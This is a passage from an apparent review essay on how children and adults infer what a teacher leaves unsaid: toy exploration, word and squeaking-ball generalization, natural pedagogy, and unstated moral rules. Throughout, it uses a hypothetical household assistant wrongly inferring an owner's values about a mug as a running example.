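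*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, a Hungarian experiment with 148 preschoolers, is a more independent check. It used a new toy and replaced the key sentence with a weaker one, "This is how this toy can be played with!" Children who had a complete lesson tried 4.44 kinds of action on average and found 0.72 of the other functions, while children whose lesson the experimenter interrupted tried 6.16 and found 1.34. The difference in kinds of action was statistically reliable when the researchers compared the complete lesson with their other three experimental conditions. The difference in functions found narrowly missed the stricter threshold they had set because they ran two tests, although taught children did find significantly fewer than a separate group of 20 who had seen no demonstration.

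The finding that teaching narrows children's play has held up better than the finding that it shortens their play. Taught children appear to keep playing but try fewer things. Bonawitz and colleagues found shorter play in their first experiment but not in their second. Play time did not differ reliably in either of the toddler experiments, and in Hungary the children played for about five minutes whether or not anyone had taught them.

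One attempt to repeat the result failed. In *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*, Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) ran the task online, with teachers on video and toys that children explored by clicking. Each of the 114 children saw one teacher give a lesson and another set off a function by accident. The demonstrated function received 17.8% of their clicks after the lesson and 20.3% after the accident, a small but statistically significant difference in the opposite direction from the original result.

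Bass and colleagues suggest several reasons. A child might wonder why someone who had pressed a button by mistake was recording herself, and why she then pressed it again. Children may also be unsure how digital toys work and suspect that a button could do more the next time. The study also differed from the live ones by limiting play to 90 seconds and giving each child two toys. Whatever the reason, the demonstrations did little to keep these children on the function they were shown. In the live experiments, taught children spent between half and two-thirds of their time on that function, although time and clicks aren't quite the same measure. So the effect may depend on a teacher in the room or a toy the child can hold, and nobody has yet shown it in unsupervised online play.

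Age also affects exploration. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (Colantonio, Bass and colleagues, 2025) analysed the play of 432 children aged 3 to 11 in five studies, including the one with the online toys. Older children varied their play more and repeated themselves less. The older preschoolers in Hungary also explored more thoroughly. Comparisons between small groups could mislead if one group happened to be older, but Bonawitz and colleagues found no age difference between their groups.

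### What keeps children exploring

Children explore more when they have a reason to think the lesson is incomplete. The simplest reasons are that the teacher had to stop or that she didn't know the toy. In the first experiment of Bonawitz and colleagues, children in both situations found more of the toy's other functions, on average, than the taught children, although all of them had seen the same squeak. A teacher who is short of time could apparently keep a child exploring by saying that there is more she hasn't shown.

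Children also consider whether a teacher has left things out before. In the second of the 2014 experiments, six-year-olds saw a teacher demonstrate one function of a toy. Some of them knew that the toy had only that function, and the others knew that it had more. The teacher then demonstrated one function of a new toy. The children who knew the teacher had left out functions of the first toy explored the new one more widely. They allowed for an unreliable teacher, as the theory says a learner should, but they could do so only because they had found out about the earlier omission. If an assistant learns to doubt the owner's lessons only after throwing away the mug, the doubt comes too late to prevent that mistake.

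Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that a teacher could also wait and let the child investigate first. The Hungarian experiment comes close to testing this. In two of its conditions, the children played until they found one function themselves, and the experimenter then briefly took the toy away. Some children heard "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" and the rest heard only "Super." Then they all got the toy back.

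Children who heard the full sentence after finding a function themselves then tried 5.75 kinds of action on average, compared with 4.44 for children who had seen a demonstration with the same sentence. They found 1.09 further functions, compared with 0.72. On neither measure were they significantly below children who had seen no demonstration. This may be because the adult was approving a function the child had found rather than choosing one to show, so the child could infer little from her silence about the rest of the toy.

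This result also bears on the attention explanation. The children spent 53% of their time on the function after the adult's approval and 52% after a demonstration. If attention to one function were all that narrowed play, the two groups should have tried about equally many things.

The experiment leaves some doubt about how much protection discovery gives. The researchers replaced ten children in the discovery conditions who wouldn't explore or couldn't find a function, so the remaining children may have been keener explorers than average. Across the demonstration and discovery conditions combined, children who had heard the teaching sentence tried fewer kinds of action (5.09 against 6.12), and there was no clear sign that discovery removed this difference. Whether the child or the adult had found the first function mattered only for the number of functions found. The delay was also short,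 because it ended as soon as the child found anything.

Another remedy is to ask instead of tell. A *pedagogical question* is one that a person asks to teach, already knowing the answer. For example, in a study that Colantonio and colleagues describe, children received coloured envelopes with small toys inside, and the experimenter asked, "How might the things in the blue envelopes go together?" The question shows the child that the blue envelopes are worth her time, without revealing what she will find or implying that there is nothing else to find.

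Yu, Landrum and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning supports effective transmission of knowledge and increased exploratory learning*, compared questions with statements among 180 children aged four to six. Some were taught directly by a teacher who knew the answer. Others heard a question, either from a knowledgeable teacher or from someone who didn't know the answer. Direct instruction taught the lesson but reduced exploration, as in the earlier studies. The knowledgeable teacher's question also taught the lesson, and these children explored and learned more. This held whether she asked the child directly or the child overheard her asking someone else. The same question from someone who didn't know the answer did not have these effects.

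So a question helps only if the child believes that the person asking knows something and asked about this part of the toy for a reason. The child still assumes that this is teaching, and the question directs attention to one part without implying that there is nothing to find in the rest. This is an advantage over the interrupted or ignorant demonstrator, who keeps exploration open by giving the child less reason to rely on the lesson. An assistant could be the learner who hears such a question or the one who asks it.

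Questions can also mislead children. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children change their answers in response to neutral follow-up questions*, studied what happens when someone who knows the answer asks a child the same question twice. The second question adds no information about the subject, but a child who expects the asker to know the answer may assume she wouldn't have asked again if the first answer had been correct, and so change it. If a teacher repeats a question only because she didn't hear the reply, the child could abandon a correct answer.

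### From toys to values

The toy experiments make it likely that young children treat a teacher's silence as evidence, at least when she is in the room, and that they interpret the same demonstration differently when she isn't trying to teach. The assistant throws away the mug because it makes the same inference from silence, but values differ from toys in ways that could make a learner draw that inference more or less readily.

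Most parts of a toy do nothing, and Bonawitz and colleagues build this into their account. In it, a teacher demonstrates the working parts because they are rare, so a child can reasonably suppose that any part the teacher doesn't demonstrate does nothing. The owner of a kitchen, by contrast, probably has preferences about nearly everything in it, too many to show in a morning. A learner who knew this would infer less from her silence about any one object.

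A child also loses much less by exploring a toy than the assistant does by asking about a mug. If she pulls a tube and it does nothing, she has lost a second. By the reasoning that applied to the assistant's question, she should keep pulling tubes even when she thinks it very unlikely that they do anything. Taught children still hold back, which suggests either that the lesson left them quite sure there was nothing else to find or that something besides belief, such as politeness or the charm of the squeaker, kept them from exploring. An assistant with the same belief as the child would have more reason to stop, because it explores by interrupting the owner with questions.

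A four-year-old who leaves the other tubes alone may believe that they do nothing, which is like the assistant's mistake about the mug. Or she may believe that she isn't supposed to touch them, which is like the robot's mistake about the grass. We can't tell which she believes by counting the tubes she pulls.

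## Experiments on how far learners generalize

Learners have to decide which other things a lesson applies to, just as a child with one toy has to decide what else it does. If the owner of the kitchen shows the assistant how to oil a chopping board, the lesson might apply to that board, all wooden boards or everything wooden in the house. The lesson might also be about how she likes things done or how anyone would want them done. Psychologists study these decisions by giving people a few examples and seeing which new cases they treat the same way.

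### Narrow meanings for new words

Suppose someone calls three dalmatians "feps". The word could mean dalmatians, dogs or animals. If she picked three feps at random, the size principle favours "dalmatians", because three random dogs would rarely all be dalmatians. But if they were all dalmatians for some other reason, the fact that they match isn't evidence of what the word means.

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) tested this on preschoolers and adults with invented words for unfamiliar objects. Some learners saw examples picked by a teacher who knew the word, while others picked examples themselves. Both children and adults applied the word only to the objects most like the examples when the teacher had picked them, but applied it more broadly when they had picked the examples themselves. Someone who has picked three similar objects knows that the similarity came from her own choice, so she can't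 use it to infer the limits of the word's meaning.

This narrowing does not always appear. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) found it only when learners saw the examples at the same time. Seeing three dalmatians side by side may draw attention to their spots, which could explain the result at least as well as reasoning about coincidences. In Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell's *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, adults encountered each new word in a series of separate situations. They tended to choose the broader everyday category, such as dogs, and seeing five dalmatians instead of three made no difference. Jenkins and colleagues (2015) tested the Bayesian account's prediction that children who know more about a category should narrow more after several examples of one type, but found that these children generalized more broadly.

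An owner's demonstrations usually come days apart, which is closer to the situation Wang and colleagues studied, so a person watching her might not narrow their generalizations much. A machine that stores every demonstration can compare them all at once, so it may narrow its generalizations more than a person would.

### Blue balls and yellow balls

Infants also limit how far they generalize, before they know many words. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, tested 15-month-olds with a box of 16 blue and yellow balls that the infants could see through a window. The experimenter took out three blue balls, one at a time, said "Look!" and squeezed each one so that it squeaked. She then handed the infant a yellow ball, which made no sound. When 12 of the 16 balls were blue, 80% of the infants squeezed the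 yellow one, compared with 33% when only four were blue.

The experimenter did the same thing in both cases, so the difference came from the box. Anyone reaching into a mostly blue box will probably pull out blue balls. Pulling three blue balls in a row from a mostly yellow box suggests that she was choosing them, which she would have reason to do if only the blue ones squeaked.

Gweon and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let β be the proportion of blue balls in the box, n the number of blue balls she takes out, and α the learner's prior probability that she draws only from the balls that squeak, rather than from the whole box. If all the balls squeak, these two ways of drawing are the same, and the chance of n blue balls is βⁿ. If only the blue ones squeak, an experimenter who draws from the squeaking balls gets blue every time, while one who draws from the whole box still gets n blue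 balls with probability βⁿ. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives the strength of the evidence that yellow balls squeak:

L = βⁿ ÷ (α + βⁿ(1 − α))

If the infant has no idea how the experimenter draws, α is 1/2. For the mostly blue box, βⁿ is 0.75³, or 0.42, and L is 0.42 ÷ (0.5 + 0.21) = 0.59. For the mostly yellow box, βⁿ is 0.25³, or 0.016, and L is 0.016 ÷ (0.5 + 0.008) = 0.03. So the evidence favours "only blue balls squeak" by less than 2 to 1 with the mostly blue box and by about 32 to 1 with the mostly yellow box.

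L is never above 1, so seeing blue balls squeak can't make it more likely that yellow ones squeak. Most infants who saw the mostly blue box squeezed the yellow ball anyway, probably because it looked similar to the blue ones and squeezing it had no downside.

The researchers then changed the number of balls and the way they came out of the box.

| Box | What the experimenter did | L | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
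|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly blue | Took out three blue balls | 0.59 | 80% |
| Mostly yellow | Took out three blue balls | 0.03 | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
| Mostly yellow | Took out two blue balls | 0.12 | 47% |
| Mostly yellow | Took out one blue ball | 0.40 | 82% |
| Mostly yellow | Shook the box until three blue balls fell out | 1.00 | 76% |
| Mostly blue | Searched for three blue balls | 0.42 | 73% |

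When the experimenter took out one ball and squeezed it six times, 82% of the infants still squeezed the yellow ball, so seeing more squeezes didn't cause the narrowing. When she shook the balls out of the box, she showed that she wasn't choosing them, which sets α to 0 and L to 1. Infants again squeezed the yellow ball, although they had seen the same three blue balls come out of the same mostly yellow box.

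In the last row, the experimenter peered into the box, took her time and said "Aha, here it is, look!" with each ball. These signs of deliberate choice set α to 1 but hardly reduced squeezing. Most of the balls were blue, so she would probably have found three blue ones whether or not the yellow ones squeaked.

Suppose the mug is one of a hundred things in the kitchen that the owner cares about, and she handles three of them at random. She will miss the mug 97% of the time, so if she doesn't handle it, an assistant that assumes strong sampling should barely lower its estimate of the probability that she values it. In the earlier example, strong sampling halved this estimate only because she had so few possible demonstrations. But a teacher who wanted the assistant to keep the mug safe would have chosen to handle it, however many other things were in the room.

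The experiments can't show whether the infants thought the experimenter was teaching them, because models of teaching make similar predictions for this task, as Gweon and colleagues point out. The results do rule out the possibility that infants assume weak sampling by default, because they would then have squeezed the yellow ball in every version. But the researchers couldn't tell whether infants assume strong sampling from the start or work out how someone is drawing the balls by watching.

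### How much adults differ

As examples accumulate within the same range, adults narrow their generalizations less than a learner who assumes strong sampling would, and they differ widely from one another. Navarro and colleagues asked 22 students questions such as which temperatures a bacterium could survive, given a few temperatures at which it was known to live. The students then saw more examples, often from much the same range. A learner who assumes strong sampling should become surer that the bacterium dies outside that range. On average, the students lowered their estimates for values outside the range by only 2.3 percentage points each time they saw more examples.

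Individual students differed widely from the average. Navarro and colleagues estimated θ, the probability that an observation is a fresh draw from the category, for each student on each problem. On the bacterium problem, one student's answers fitted a θ of 0.02 and another's a θ of 0.47. On a problem about when an animal forages, some students' answers best fitted a θ of 1, which is pure strong sampling.

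A story about a helpful person didn't change this. In a second experiment, 20 adults imagined exploring a jungle. Some read that a local guide had given them delicious fruit, while others read that they had gathered it more or less at random. The guide's choices should have been more informative about which fruits were good to eat, but the estimates of θ were about the same in both groups. Navarro and colleagues think the stories may have been too subtle, and that letting people see who picks the examples, as Xu and Tenenbaum did, would have more effect.

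Low values of θ only delay the narrowing. Navarro and colleagues show that with enough examples, every learner with a θ above zero reaches the same conclusion as a strong sampler. In the kitchen example, with the same three demonstrations and penalties as before, an assistant with a θ of 0.1 multiplies the odds against the mug by 1.2 each morning that the owner wipes only the surfaces. After seven such mornings, it would still ask before throwing the mug away, but after eight it would not.

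### A theory that teaching widens

In all these experiments, learners who thought someone had chosen the examples generalized less, if their conclusions changed at all. But a well-known theory of infancy predicts that being taught makes children generalize more. Csibra and Gergely propose in *Natural pedagogy* (2009) that human communication is adapted to pass on general knowledge. They argue that infants are sensitive to *ostensive signals*, which show that someone is addressing them. Gergely, Egyed and Király list some of these signals in *On pedagogy*: eye contact, the infant's own name, the sing-song voice adults use with babies, and responses timed to what the baby does.

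According to the theory, an infant who receives such signals expects the adult to refer to something and expects what follows to be true of more than that one thing. If an adult catches a baby's eye and shows her that a particular cup has a lid that twists off, the baby should conclude that cups of that kind have lids that twist off. She can't see the reasons for much of what adults do, so a lesson about only that cup would be of little use to her. Shamsudheen, in a 2021 thesis, calls such lessons "nonverbal generics" because infants seem to interpret them the way adults interpret a sentence like "dogs bark". Not every lesson is general, however. Gergely says in *Pedagogy Week* that infants also use this kind of communication to learn about their particular situation.

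If the knowledge is also shared, it should hold for other people as well as other cups. This part of the theory matters most for values because what people like, unlike how a lid works, may differ from person to person.

### Her taste or everyone's

Repacholi and Gopnik tested when infants realise that other people's tastes differ from their own. According to the review *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking*, the infants preferred crackers to broccoli, while an adult showed the opposite preference. The adult then asked for food without looking at either dish. The 14-month-olds gave her crackers, and the 18-month-olds gave her broccoli. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) note that in later studies even the older toddlers' ability to set aside their own preference was fragile.

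The older infants may have given the adult broccoli because they thought she liked it, or because they thought broccoli was good and their own dislike of it didn't matter. Distinguishing between these explanations requires having a different person ask the infants for food.

Egyed, Király and Gergely (2013), in *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy*, tested whether 18-month-olds would apply one adult's preference to another adult. The infants watched an adult react with pleasure to one unfamiliar object and with disgust to another. She used ostensive signals to address some infants before reacting, but did not address the others. A second adult, who had shown no feelings about either object, then asked for one of them. The infants whom the first adult had addressed tended to hand over the object she had liked, while the unaddressed infants showed no such preference. When the first adult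 made the request instead, unaddressed infants gave her the object she had liked.

That last result shows that the unaddressed infants noticed which object the adult liked, because they acted on it for her. This rules out the explanation that ostensive signals just make infants pay more attention, and that infants who didn't receive them missed her preference. The unaddressed infants treated her liking as her own taste, while the addressed infants treated it as something true of the object.

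The unaddressed infants seem to have attributed a separate reward function to the adult they watched, while the addressed infants behaved as if everyone shared the same one.

Suppose the owner of the kitchen opens a tin of lavender polish and grimaces. If the assistant happens to see this, it may learn that she dislikes lavender. If she looks at the assistant before she grimaces, an assistant that reasons like the addressed infants concludes that lavender polish is bad. When her husband asks it to polish his desk, it doesn't use the lavender polish, although he bought the tin and likes the smell. The assistant is right about her dislike but wrongly attributes it to him as well.

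In Egyed and colleagues' study, the second adult had given no sign of her own taste, so it was sensible to guess that she shared the first adult's. Guessing this way becomes a problem when people openly disagree. *Evaluating the Replicability and Specificity of Evidence for Natural Pedagogy Theory* (Silverstein, 2020) describes an earlier study by Gergely and colleagues in which 14-month-olds watched two adults repeatedly show opposite feelings about two objects, one liking what the other disliked. When one adult appeared three times as often as the other, the infants later looked longer at whichever adult went against the more frequent feeling, even if she was only repeating her own. Infants usually look longer at what they don't expect, so these infants seem to have counted the reactions to each object without tracking who had them. In a household of four, an assistant that learned this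 way would throw away the mug one person valued if the other three thought it was rubbish.

Learners are often right to generalize from one person to everyone, though. A cook who washes her hands after touching raw chicken is showing a novice a practice that applies in every kitchen, and a novice who took it for her personal habit might make someone ill. Most of what adults show babies also applies to everyone, so babies may do well to assume that it does. The same assumption is riskier for the assistant because it works for particular people and needs to know what each of them wants.

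### Failed replications

Silverstein argues that much of the evidence for natural pedagogy has simpler explanations. The experiment with the two disagreeing adults had no comparison group of unaddressed infants, so it doesn't show that ostensive signals mattered. The infants could have associated each object with the expression they saw with it most often. Egyed and colleagues did compare addressed and unaddressed infants, using older infants and a different test.

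Silverstein's own replications concern a different part of the theory, the claim that ostensive signals lead infants to think about kinds of object. In an experiment by Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008), nine-month-olds watched a video in which a woman either greeted them and pointed at an object or ignored them and reached for it. Screens then hid the object, and when they opened, it had been replaced by another, moved or stayed the same. Infants she had greeted looked longer when the object had been replaced, and the others looked longer when it had moved. This fitted the theory well, because an object's appearance helps to identify its kind, while its location does not.

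Silverstein and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment twice, registering their plans in advance. For the second attempt, they adjusted the method after talking to one of the original researchers. Neither attempt found the pattern, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no effect. Infants did look more at the woman's face when she greeted them and more at her hand when she reached. The researchers had based their sample size on the original study's, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

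Simple attention might also explain one of the theory's other findings, that infants follow an adult's gaze after eye contact. In an experiment Silverstein reviews, six-month-olds also followed an adult's gaze after she shivered, which draws attention but doesn't communicate anything.

Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, accepts that infants attend to eye contact and baby talk but doubts that these tendencies evolved for teaching. Newly hatched quail chicks, for example, also prefer sounds that respond to their own calls. She argues that infants start with general tendencies that help them bond and learn socially, and become good pupils through experience. The results from the Mayan toddlers fit this view, since the older toddlers kept more closely to what they had been taught. If Heyes is right, how widely children apply a lesson may depend on their earlier experience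 of being taught.

None of this directly contradicts the experiment by Egyed and colleagues, but it means the case for widening over people rests mainly on that one experiment, and the theory behind it has lost some of its support.

### Narrower in what respect?

A learner has to decide separately what else is true of an object, which other objects a lesson covers, and which people it holds for. The findings would conflict only if these decisions all fell on a single scale from less to more generalization.

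| What the learner has to decide | Effect of a lesson |
|---|---|
| What else is true of this object? | Narrower: children try fewer of a toy's other parts |
| Which other objects does this cover? | Perhaps as far as the edge of the kind, and no further |
| Which other people does this hold for? | Wider: infants treat one adult's liking as everyone's |

The row about objects combines a narrowing effect with a broadening one. When a teacher chooses three dalmatians to illustrate a word, the learner takes the word to mean "dalmatians" rather than "dogs". According to natural pedagogy, showing an infant one object makes her think about others like it too. Both effects would lead the learner to a conclusion about a kind of object. The broadening effect is less certain, because Silverstein and colleagues failed to confirm that part of the theory.

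Infants seem to treat objects and people differently when they generalize preferences. In *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, 13-month-olds extended a person's preference to other objects of the same kind but not to another person. The same paper describes earlier experiments in which infants watched an agent repeatedly approach one object. They were surprised when it switched to a second object only if that object had been there all along. The agent's earlier approaches show a preference only if it could have approached something else.

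By that standard, the owner who wiped her counters showed no preference for them over the mug. A pedagogic learner can still infer a preference, because it treats every other value she could have demonstrated as if it were an object she had passed over.

Both errors can affect the same mug. Suppose the assistant first worked for another family, who looked straight at the assistant and dropped a cracked mug in the bin. A literal assistant learns only what that family does with cracked mugs, but a pedagogic one may infer what people in general do with them, and start work for the owner only 10% sure that she would want to keep hers. With the penalties used earlier, 10% is too low for it to ask, so it would throw the mug away before she had shown it anything.

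## Experiments on learning moral rules from a teacher

A person can state her values to a learner as rules, but rules leave gaps too. In February 1981, New Zealand's cricketers needed six runs from the last ball to tie a one-day match against Australia. A batsman can score six only by hitting the ball over the boundary without a bounce, so the Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground, which made that impossible. The written rules allowed this, but it caused an outcry that eventually involved the Australian prime minister. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, describe the incident as a clash between the written rules and an unwritten one.

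In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) use the term *underdetermination problem* for the fact that the rules a learner has heard can't settle every new case. Learners can settle the rest with a *closure principle*, a rule for cases nobody mentioned. One such principle is *natural liberty*, under which whatever is not forbidden is permitted. A child who assumes it and hears "You can't play in the living room" will feel free to play anywhere else in the house. Another is *residual prohibition*, under which whatever is not permitted is forbidden. A child who assumes it and hears "You can play in the living room" will play nowhere else.

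Suppose the owner of the kitchen gives the assistant rules about bleach, the oven and the cat, but none about the mug, which she also left out when she wiped the counters. The assistant may throw the mug away under natural liberty but not under residual prohibition.

### The barn that nobody mentioned

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, used the theory of pedagogical sampling to predict which principle people would adopt. A helpful teacher would give a complete list, so if she lists what is forbidden, her pupils should infer that everything else is allowed (natural liberty). If she lists what is allowed, they should infer that everything else is forbidden (residual prohibition). Nichols and Gaus found this pattern across several experiments.

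Stegall and colleagues repeated the test with 80 adults, who read about a farm with four barns where an older mouse teaches the others the Rules of Mice. Half read that mice are allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and the other half read that mice must not visit either. All 80 then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible, forbidden and obligatory it was for a mouse called Marky to visit the green barn. Another 40 adults answered the same questions after reading that mice must visit the red and yellow barns.

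| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit them | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

In Gaus and Nichols's experiments, people who had read two permissions were fairly sure that the green barn was off limits to mice, and people who had read two prohibitions were almost certain that it was open to them. Some explained their answers much as the theory would. One expected the rules to mention the green barn if it was off limits. Another reasoned the same way but added that there was "no way to know for certain".

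People seem to draw the inference from prohibitions more reliably than the one from permissions. In Gaus and Nichols's first two experiments, with 114 and 49 participants, people taught prohibitions favoured natural liberty more than chance would explain, but the answers of those taught permissions didn't differ reliably from chance. Nichols and Gaus found that people taught one rule of each kind still tended to infer natural liberty. Household instructions usually mix the two kinds, so someone who read a typical set would probably lean towards thinking that anything it doesn't mention is allowed.

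A list of chores, which are obligations, had a much less clear effect on the adults. Stegall and colleagues conclude that adults infer natural liberty from obligations too. The average rating for "forbidden" was reliably below the middle of the scale, but the average rating for permissibility, 4.02, was not reliably above it. The permissibility ratings were also spread almost as widely as a six-point scale allows, so many people must have answered near one end or the other. Some apparently thought that a mouse who had visited both barns could do as it liked, and others that it should visit only those two.

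The story said that "The Rules of Mice Book has only two rules," which made the task easier than real life. If a complete rule book forbids two other barns, nothing in it forbids the green one, and a reader can work that out without thinking about the teacher. But this doesn't explain the answers of people who read permissions, because a complete book with only two permissions forbids nothing. They may have wondered why anyone would bother to allow the red barn unless barns were normally forbidden.

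That would be an inference about why somebody chose those rules, which is close to the teaching assumption. The toy experiments used accidents and interruptions as comparisons, but Stegall and colleagues didn't include a group that came across the same rules in some other way. Their results therefore fit the theory of teaching but don't show that people need to believe they are being taught.

### Younger children are stricter

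Stegall and colleagues also told a simpler version of the story to 103 children aged four to six. After hearing that the red and yellow barns were "okay", 23 of 34 children said it was not okay for Marky to go into the green one, a result just short of statistical significance. After hearing that both were "not okay", 25 of 35 said the green barn was okay, and older children were more likely to say so. After hearing that mice "have to" go into the two barns, 23 of 33 said the green barn was not okay, whereas adults had leaned slightly the other way.

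The researchers were still recruiting children at that point. A fuller paper, *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), covers 115 adults and 120 children and reports that the change happens at about age five. Younger children who were taught prohibitions were also restrictive about the case the rules didn't mention.

Stegall and colleagues point out that young children tend to enforce norms strictly and to confuse what someone ought to do with what someone can do. But a four-year-old may also treat the two barns as examples, and reason that if the red barn and the yellow barn are both forbidden, perhaps barns in general are.

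That could be a sensible way to read some lists. Suppose the owner tells the assistant not to throw away the blue jug or the chipped plate. The mug can go if she was listing everything she wants to keep, but it should stay if she was giving examples of the sort of thing she keeps, because it is old, damaged crockery too. Barns that differ only in colour give an adult little reason to think the rule-giver had a wider category in mind, so the experiment favours reading the list as complete, which many real lists would not.

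### When the unmentioned action could do harm

Nichols and Gaus found that people were less inclined to infer natural liberty when the unmentioned action could be harmful. If people applied the closure principle mechanically, harm would make no difference, because a list can omit both harmful and harmless actions.

The theory of teaching can account for the difference. A teacher can leave out what she expects her listeners to know already, as the owner could when she and the assistant both thought the mug was probably a keepsake. Someone teaching the rules of a farm can expect her listeners to know that they shouldn't burn down a barn. She would probably leave that rule out whether or not she cared about it, so her listeners learn little from its omission.

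Another possible explanation is that people also apply moral rules they already had, whatever the teacher omits, much as the worker carrying boxes walks round a vase that his contract doesn't mention. The two explanations make different predictions about a learner whose teacher knows it has no moral background. If people are reasoning about the teacher, they should expect her to spell everything out for such a learner, and so should again take her silence about a harmful action as permission, whereas if they are applying their own rules, they still wouldn't.

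Under either explanation, the learner has to recognise the harm. A new assistant with ordinary common sense might hesitate to mix bleach with another cleaner even if nobody had warned it. But throwing out a cracked mug looks like tidying up if the assistant doesn't know the mug's connection to the owner's grandmother. The caution that Nichols and Gaus found is therefore better at protecting what nearly everyone values than at protecting one person's attachments. It also only weakened the inference to liberty, so some learners may not stop and ask even when they recognise a risk.

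### Doing harm and allowing it

A learner also has to work out what kind of conduct a rule covers. Suppose the owner scolds the assistant three times, for deliberately throwing out a jar, then a scarf, then a wooden spoon. The assistant could conclude that it mustn't throw away her things, or that it mustn't let her things get thrown away. Then a guest who is helping to clear up drops the mug in the bin. If the assistant learned only the first rule, it can leave the mug there.

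Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, call a rule *act-based* if it forbids producing an outcome but not merely allowing it, and *consequence-based* if it forbids both. People tend to assume that a new rule is act-based. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post on these experiments, participants who saw examples of people breaking a rule by doing something applied the rule to similar acts, but not to someone who had failed to prevent the same outcome. Participants extended the rule to omissions only when the examples included some.

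Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that the size principle can explain this. The wider rule forbids everything the act-based rule forbids, and also forbids failing to prevent the outcome. If the wider rule were right, it would be a coincidence that every example was an act. Suppose acts are half of the ways to break the wider rule. Each example then doubles the odds in favour of the narrower rule, so the owner's three scoldings would favour it by 8 to 1.

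One example would favour an act-based rule by only 2 to 1, yet Ayars and Nichols report that people inferred such a rule from a single deliberate violation. The odds would be higher if failures to prevent an outcome were much more common than acts that cause it. Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people have an *overhypothesis*, a belief about what rules are generally like. Most rules that people encounter are act-based, so they expect a new rule to be act-based too.

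The experiments varied the rules participants saw before a new one. In the first study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, and then a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. In a second study, participants were more likely to think this after learning three consequence-based rules than after learning one. In a third, participants who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too.

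These results make it plausible that people learn the bias from experience, although a bias that a few examples can shift could still be innate. They also suggest a remedy, which is for the owner to sometimes correct the assistant for what it let happen. The assistant may then come to expect her other rules to cover omissions too.

If the owner wants the mug to survive, a rule against the assistant throwing it out captures only part of what she values. A reward function based on what happens to the mug gives its loss the same low score no matter who threw it out. In other cases the narrow reading is right. If she tells the assistant not to read her letters, she may not want it to stop her sister from reading them.

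May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, objects that many of the wrongs people do one another are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols's theory can allow for these, because a learner who sees people blamed for omissions should infer a wider rule. But May thinks wide rules are so common that a theory of moral learning must explain them as fully as narrow ones.

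### Whom a rule covers

According to the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, the Mbuti people of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, use this example to ask how people learn that a rule applies only to some groups. They argue that the size principle could explain this learning, because a learner who only hears about violations by one group has reason to think that the rule covers only that group. Many psychologists instead attribute it to a tribal bias.

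In one study, 480 adults saw an island where two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, lived together. About a third of each group wore ribbons. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers from one group, each with the words "This is against the rule." The participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. The evidence that the rule applies only to the group in the video is strong if that group is a small minority, since four violators picked at random from the whole island would rarely all belong to it.

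The table compares the adults' judgments with the model in Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, for a learner who initially considers a narrow rule and an inclusive one equally likely.

| Violators' group as a share of the island | Judgments that the rule covered the other group | Model's belief in an inclusive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
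| 80% | 48% | 29% |
| 100% | 71% | 50% |

In the last row, participants had seen only one group on the island before they judged an outsider. As the model predicts, they took the rule to be narrower when the violators came from a smaller group. But they were still much more inclusive than the model predicts, and Partington and colleagues suggest that people expect rules to apply widely.

No single expectation of that kind fits all four rows, if the share of judgments reflects how strongly people believed in an inclusive rule. To match the judgments in the 50% row, the model would have to start with an inclusive rule being about ten times as likely as a narrow one. That ratio would have to be about 240 for the 20% row and only about two for the 80% row. People may have given each example less weight than the model does, as the students did when they estimated which temperatures bacteria could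 survive.

Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children aged five to eight. The seven- and eight-year-olds took the size of the group into account, while the five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone in either case. The younger children resembled the infants who treated one adult's liking for an object as something everyone shared.

The same reasoning could lead the assistant to infer a rule about one person's belongings. Suppose the owner complains whenever it moves her papers but never mentions her husband's. If nearly all the papers in the house are hers, her silence about his is little evidence that the rule excludes them. If most are his and the assistant moves them just as often, it might infer that the rule covers only hers. But she may complain about her own papers because those are the ones she notices, and then her silence about his is no evidence that he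 doesn't mind.

### Norms that nobody taught

Children can also infer a rule that no one has stated. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues report in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016) that three-year-olds who saw an adult do something, with no sign that a norm applied, concluded that there was a right way to do it and enforced it on others. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* describes a typical procedure, in which a child sees one person use an unfamiliar object and then protests when another person uses it differently.

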